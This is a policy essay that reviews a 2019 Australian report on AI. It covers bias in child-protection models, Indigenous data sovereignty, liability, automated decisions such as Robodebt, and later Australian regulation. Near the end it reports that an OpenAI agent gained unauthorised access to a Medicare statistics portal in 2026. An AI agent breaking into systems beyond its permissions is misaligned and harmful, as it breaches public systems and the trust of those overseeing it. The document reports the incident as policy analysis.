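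Neither of the report's passages on the model mentions this. Chapter 4 says that potentially biased algorithms in child protection already affect Indigenous families disproportionately, but the figures it gives describe decisions by people. They come partly from Keddell and Davie's *Inequalities and Child Protection System Contact in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2018). Māori made up 40% of children notified to the authorities and 60% at the stage of decisions to remove children into foster care. If both figures describe the same group, notified Māori children were 2.25 times as likely to be removed as other notified children.

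Later official figures show that most of the gap arises earlier in the process. *Factors associated with disparities experienced by Māori children* (2023), by Oranga Tamariki, New Zealand's ministry for children, compares Māori children with a group labelled "NZ European and Other" over the ten years to March 2020. The ratios below show how much more likely Māori children were than the other group to reach each stage for the first time, once they had reached the one before.

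| Stage | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Report of concern | 3.26 | 1.25 |
| Assessment or investigation | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Family conference or agreement | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| Placement in care | Negligible difference | Negligible difference |

The controls, which include parents' income and contact with the prison system, account for much of the gap, but that doesn't make the gap fair. If police treat Māori more harshly, controlling for a parent's criminal record hides discrimination. Oranga Tamariki warns that its controls may be biased in this way.

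Researchers still disagree about which causes of the ethnic disparities to emphasise. In AUT's *Ethnic disparities in child protection*, Denise Wilson, who co-wrote a study with Vaithianathan and others, says the findings signal that Māori are likely to be treated differently, and wants scrutiny of bias in who gets reported. Emily Keddell, quoted by the University of Otago (2019), also points to poverty, and says exposure bias in deprived neighbourhoods can combine with racial bias. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that the causes are poorly understood. Separating these causes would take evidence on how people treat similar families of different ethnicities.

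This uncertainty matters because the Auckland model predicted *substantiated* maltreatment, meaning cases that the authorities had investigated and confirmed. If people report Māori families more readily, the authorities will confirm more cases among them, and a model trained on those cases will rate Māori families as higher risk because of the extra reporting.

Accurate records wouldn't remove every problem either. In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 children, of whom 120 in the first and 36 in the second have been maltreated. A model flags 200 children in the first group and 60 in the second. In each group, half of the flagged children have been maltreated, and the model finds 83% of all maltreated children. But it wrongly flags 100 of the 880 other children in the first group (11%) and 30 of the 964 in the second (3%). Walsh and colleagues note that a system can't be fair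 in every sense at once, so someone has to choose which errors matter most.

### Who controls Indigenous data

The report argues that Indigenous people should help make such choices. It cites their right to self-determination under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and a review of the Auckland model that recommended involving Māori at every stage, from design to evaluation. That review was not wholly independent, since Vaithianathan was one of its six authors.

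Walsh and colleagues recognise that some people would rather opt out. Doing so can disadvantage them when a system is tied to health care or welfare. The Auckland model's original data covered only families who had received benefits, so the surest way for a family to stay out of the data was to avoid claiming benefits.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them. The right belongs to groups as well as individuals. Anonymous statistics can still stigmatise a community, and consent forms and rights to erasure do not prevent this. Outsiders can also misread the data. Families who share money and food across several households may look poorer in electronic records than they are, and a model may wrongly label them vulnerable.

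Maggie Walter, an Aboriginal sociologist, and Tahu Kukutai, a Māori demographer, wrote the input paper on Indigenous data sovereignty. Both helped to found the groups described in Box 29. In Australia, the Maiam nayri Wingara collective and its partners called in 2018 for Indigenous control over data from creation to dissemination. In New Zealand, Te Mana Raraunga asserts Māori rights over Māori data in its charter and is exploring how *tikanga* (Māori ethics and processes) could guide the use of that data. Walter and Kukutai are advocates, but they also know the subject better than the seven people who wrote the report.

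The report's support for Indigenous control of data about Indigenous peoples weakens as it goes on. Section 7.3 first says that Indigenous peoples need to be "the decision makers" about this data, but ends by saying only that they need to be included in the discussions. The six key findings and the points beneath them don't mention Indigenous people.

Governments have since moved some way towards sharing control of Indigenous data. In the 2020 National Agreement on Closing the Gap, Australian governments promised Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander organisations better access to local data. In its 2024 Framework for Governance of Indigenous Data, the federal government told public servants to work in partnership with Indigenous people, but the framework gives communities no legal power to refuse a use of their data. In New Zealand, the Māori organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga published a data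 governance model for government agencies in 2023.

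## Regulation, a national AI body and what governments did

In the executive summary, Walsh and colleagues argue that Australia should apply its existing laws to AI and "make modifications only where necessary", rather than create a new body of law (Chapter 5 and the human rights section of Chapter 4 give the details). They also propose a national strategy and an independent AI body that might write and enforce its own rules. These positions are hard to reconcile, and Australian governments have moved between them since.

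### Existing law first

An employer who rejects people for being too old breaks federal discrimination law whether a manager or a program makes the decision. The Privacy Act applies to personal information no matter what machine collects it. Laws like these have a practical advantage because nobody has to define AI before applying them. Researchers don't agree on a definition, and a law written around the AI of 2019 might have fitted ChatGPT badly three years later.

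Competition law is a harder case. Rod Sims, then head of Australia's competition regulator, warned in 2017 that if rival companies use similar pricing algorithms, each program may learn separately that high prices are more profitable and keep them high. Collusion is illegal, but it involves an agreement or some other cooperation between companies, which may be absent here. Walsh and colleagues suggest updating competition policy to deal with data monopolies, so they didn't think existing law was complete.

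Human rights law is the weakest part of the argument. Australia has ratified the main treaties, but a treaty has full legal effect there only once a parliament writes it into domestic law, and Australia's parliaments have done that for only some of the rights. UN bodies can hear complaints but can't enforce their findings. Australia has no national bill of rights, and the report lists Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory as the only places with their own, although Queensland had passed a Human Rights Act in February 2019, five months before publication. Existing frameworks therefore offer the "ample scope" the report describes for dealing with discrimination, but much less for protecting, say, freedom of expression.

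Even a good law is hard to enforce when breaches are hard to detect. Chapter 4 describes a New South Wales police tool for identifying likely offenders, which led officers to target young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people disproportionately. Racial discrimination had been illegal since 1975, but if the police don't disclose what factors a tool uses, the people it selects can't easily show that they were treated unlawfully.

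Foreign law also limits Australia's control over AI. Walsh and colleagues expected the EU's data protection regulation to be one of the biggest constraints on AI in Australia. It can apply to any Australian business that sells to people in the EU or monitors them there. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Australia's own Privacy Act, by contrast, exempts many businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less.

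### When nobody could foresee the harm

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care against it. Walsh and colleagues think this test may not work for machine learning, because the people who build a system may not know what it has learned. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a program on ten pictures of wolves and ten of huskies. Every wolf picture had snow in the background and no husky picture did, so the program learned to recognise snow. It would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf, and nobody would guess that from watching it sort the original 20 pictures.

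Making the system transparent may not settle the matter, because transparency has several meanings. It might mean that someone can hold the whole model in mind at once, make sense of each input and calculation separately, or understand the procedure by which the model learned. An engineer can understand that procedure completely and still be surprised by the result. Investigators may also explain an accident afterwards without showing that anyone could have predicted it. The authors conclude that lawyers may have to replace foreseeability as the test for AI, and that Australia shouldn't legislate on AI liability until the definitions are clearer.

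This overstates the problem. In *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), the High Court of Australia held that it is enough for a defendant to foresee harm of the same general kind, rather than the exact chain of events. A company selling a wolf detector to farmers can know that its product will sometimes mistake a dog for a wolf without knowing about the snow, and a few test pictures of huskies in winter would have exposed the fault. The report itself comes close to this view in Box 24, which compares AI to a dangerous animal and insists that no designer or manufacturer should escape liability by saying "the robot did it".

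Box 24, on driverless cars, makes narrower and more useful proposals. Under Australian consumer law, a manufacturer can be liable for a safety defect in its goods even if it took care. Software built into a car probably counts as goods, but software that the car reaches over the internet might be a service, which is subject to different rules. The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this could excuse many defects in systems that their own makers can't explain. Box 24 proposes that Parliament clarify the line between goods and services and narrow the defence, both of which it could do without defining AI. The Treasury later reviewed how consumer law applies to AI, and concluded in 2025 that the law was largely adequate.

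New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation pays people hurt in accidents regardless of who was at fault, and Walsh and colleagues suggest this as a possible model. It would compensate injured people, but it would give manufacturers less reason to be careful, and it wouldn't help someone who had lost a job or a loan.

### Appealing against a computer

People can't challenge an automated decision if they don't know about it. Walsh and colleagues want organisations to tell people when an algorithm has made a decision, explain roughly how it works and which factors it used, and offer a simple way to appeal. They also want a standard process across government and business.

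The report is less consistent about whether anyone can explain AI-powered decisions. Section 5.2 describes them as "not capable of explanation or review", but 14 pages later the report predicts that technical progress will soon remove this obstacle.

The report's main safeguard is a human decision-maker. EU law already gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. In Australia, the Home Affairs department follows a "golden rule" that a person must make any adverse decision, such as refusing a visa. Box 25 argues that existing appeal processes are adequate if a person always decides, with the algorithm as one input among several. But an official with 200 recommendations to review in a day may simply approve them all. The report acknowledges that it "remains to be seen" how well human involvement works.

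The report gives the example of MiDAS, an automated system that Michigan used for 22 months to look for fraud in unemployment claims. When no human reviewed its findings, 93% of them were wrong. The state falsely accused more than 20,000 people, who faced fines of US$10,000 to US$50,000.

Australia had a similar case in the scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2016, the welfare agency took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits, and the agency would demand money back. The person then had to prove the debt wrong. In November 2019, four months after the report came out, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis.

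Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it is a good test of the argument. Existing law did cover it, as Walsh and colleagues would have predicted, and Australia also had 27 official principles for automated government decisions, dating from 2004. Stopping the practice still took more than three years and a court case, and most people with a disputed welfare debt can't afford to sue. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them.

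### Five actions and one body

The report's national framework is a strategy for AI, for which Walsh and colleagues suggest five actions:

1. Educate the public about AI.
2. Advise buyers, especially public agencies and smaller firms, on how AI systems interact with society and the law.
3. Improve governance and regulation "through existing arbiters and institutions".
4. Require developers to work across disciplines and aim for good social effects.
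5. Invest in AI research and skills.

The independent body would lead this work. The sixth key finding describes it as similar to a research institute, where engineers, lawyers and social scientists share staff and run long projects. Section 5.4 says it might also take on "rule making, monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution". The authors compare it to the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. But the existing organisations they suggest expanding are not regulators. They are Data61, the data research arm of the national science agency CSIRO, and Standards Australia, which writes technical standards.

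These proposals conflict in two places. The body's possible role in resolving disputes conflicts with Box 25, which advises against a new central authority for challenges to automated decisions because it would soon have to act as "a ministry for a wide variety of departments". The body could set minimum standards for notices and explanations while courts, tribunals and agencies continued to hear appeals. That would also suit the third action, but the report doesn't propose this. Different experts supplied the papers on appeals and on human rights, which may be why nobody reconciled them.

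The body would also have to both promote the industry and police it, because Walsh and colleagues want it to foster innovation and protect human rights. The United States once had the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate nuclear power. Congress split the agency up in 1974 after years of complaints that it put promotion first.

The report never quite recommends a national AI body, so a government could accept its findings without creating one. Section 5.4, which is about two pages long, uses the word "could" 17 times before it reaches the national framework. The health and medical academy's notice, AAHMS's *ACOLA calls for action to harness the opportunities of AI* (2019), was firmer, referring to "the need for" a national strategy and an independent body. ACOLA's own launch release (2019) said only that the findings "recognise the importance" of a strategy. ChannelNews' *Thodey,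 Bell Join Call For Artificial Intelligence Chief* similarly described an open letter signed by Genevieve Bell, one of the report's authors, as a call for an independent regulator, but the words it quoted asked Australia to "explore the need" for a body to guide policy.

### Looking for the report's influence

ACOLA (2020) claimed in its annual report that its horizon scans "play an important role in influencing" government. This is difficult to show for the AI report. Many people were recommending national strategies and ethical principles by 2019, so similar ideas in later policy aren't enough to show influence. Better evidence would be a citation, or a distinctive proposal that later appeared in policy and had no earlier source.

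| Date | Measure | Relation to the 2019 report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | A$29.9 million for AI, partly through Data61 | Came first | Four-year funding has ended |
| November 2019 | AI Ethics Principles | Already under way | Voluntary |
| May 2021 | Human Rights Commission's technology report | Resembles it, from a shared source | No AI Safety Commissioner |
| June 2021 | AI Action Plan and National AI Centre | Resembles it in part | 2025 plan has replaced the Action Plan; the Centre moved to the industry department in 2024 |
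| March 2023 | Advice on generative AI | Follow-up by ACOLA, with one shared author | Fed into a 2023 consultation |
| September 2024 | Ten proposed mandatory guardrails | Resembles it on appeals | Set aside in 2025 |
| December 2025 | National AI Plan | Resembles its legal argument | November 2026 proposals depart from it |
| Announced November 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Resembles the body's research and advisory role | No power to enforce rules |
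| November 2026 | AI safety regulator | Resembles the body's enforcement role | Proposed, not yet law |

The 2018 funding paid for 14 industry research projects, PhD scholarships, school resources and three policy reports, according to the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' discussion paper *An AI Action Plan for all Australians* (2020). The reports were Data61's technology roadmap, its discussion paper on ethics and a plan for technical standards. The government had therefore commissioned the work behind its ethics principles a year before ACOLA published its report.

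ACOLA did try to shape the principles. On 31 May 2019 it responded to Data61's ethics paper with its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science* (2019), one of more than 140 submissions. The submission contains all five actions from ACOLA's forthcoming report in almost the same words, but leaves out the independent body, ACOLA's most concrete idea. ACOLA called Data61's eight draft principles a strong framework and didn't ask for changes, so no changes to them can be traced to its submission.

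In the 2020 discussion paper, the department credits Data61, Standards Australia and the Human Rights Commission in its history of AI policy, but not ACOLA, even though the government had also paid for ACOLA's report and had received it only a year or so before. The department's definition of AI may reflect the report, since both definitions begin "a collection of interrelated technologies used to solve problems". But the department took the wording from Data61, which Walsh and colleagues list among the project's stakeholders and which also wrote one of the input papers. ACOLA could have taken the phrase from Data61, or Data61 from ACOLA.

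The report had also suggested a national summit. *How Australia can make AI work for our economy*, an opinion article reposted by Melb PC, urgently called for one that included the wider community. In November 2019 the government held Techtonic, which it called a national AI summit. The event brought together more than 100 AI experts and was not the public conversation that Walsh and colleagues had in mind.

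The Human Rights Commission's 2021 report proposed an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent office that would build up other regulators' expertise and issue guidance. The proposal can't be credited simply to ACOLA, because Walsh and colleagues had taken their idea of a body for "responsible innovation" partly from the Commission's own 2018 issues paper. The Commission also gave clearer answers on liability and appeals than they had. It wanted the law to presume that whoever is responsible for a decision is liable for it, however they made it, and wanted people to be able to challenge AI-informed government decisions before an independent tribunal.

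The report's authors had more visible influence than the report. CSIRO credited Toby Walsh in Data61's 2019 roadmap, listing him under both Data61 and his university. In 2020 the government put Walsh and Bell among its first five nominees to the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, the science minister, Ed Husic, wanted quick advice on generative AI, and ACOLA provided it through the National Science and Technology Council, with Bell as lead author. The government's June 2023 consultation on AI regulation explicitly built on that advice. This is good evidence that ministers used ACOLA as a source of advice, but not that they acted on its 2019 report.

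### From guardrails back to existing law

Husic's consultation led to a proposal in September 2024 for ten mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. Developers and users of such systems would have had to test them, keep records, allow human oversight, tell people about AI-enabled decisions and give them a way to challenge the results. The government offered three ways to impose the guardrails: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law to coordinate the amendments, or pass a single AI Act.

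In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had found the gaps in existing law. It said AI-specific rules should be a last resort, because poorly targeted regulation could hold back investment and productivity. Husic, by then out of the ministry, wanted an AI Act. He thought that fixing laws one at a time would leave the government always reacting to the latest problem.

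In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government sided with the Productivity Commission. It chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI Safety Institute that would test advanced systems and advise government. Walsh and colleagues had proposed something very close to this six years earlier, but the Productivity Commission's advice is a much more obvious source for the plan.

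### The Medicare breach

The approach lasted less than a year. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI revealed this in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The government began a rapid review of AI laws, according to The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026). In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* describes the apology and the company's new safeguards.

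On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory rules and an AI safety regulator. The rules would cover every developer of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models that wants to operate in Australia (The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The main duties include risk assessments, security controls, incident reports and outside evaluation of models (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported plans for "significant penalties". None of this is law yet, and Mills expects legislation in early 2027 (*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, 2026).

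*Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that ministers still want the benefits of AI but cited its risks and public distrust. Experts quoted after the breach had called for stronger regulation. But *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) also pointed to gaps in the country's own cyber defences, and rules for AI developers won't secure a badly protected government website.

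Walsh and colleagues did not foresee an AI agent breaking into computer systems on its own. Chapter 5 mentions the fear of AI "going rogue" but suggests that it is "perhaps fuelled by science fiction rather than reality". Its short passage on cybersecurity covers only people who use AI in their attacks and people who attack AI systems. Their view that Parliament should change the law where existing law has a specific failure holds up better. Australian hacking offences generally require a person who intends to get in and knows they have no permission. An AI agent isn't a person, and its developer may not have intended a break-in, so these offences may not cover what the agent does.

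The planned regulator is narrower than the body the 2019 report described. Its rules are for the companies that build the most powerful models. Someone turned down by an ordinary program at a bank or welfare office would still have to find out that a program was used and appeal through whatever process already exists.
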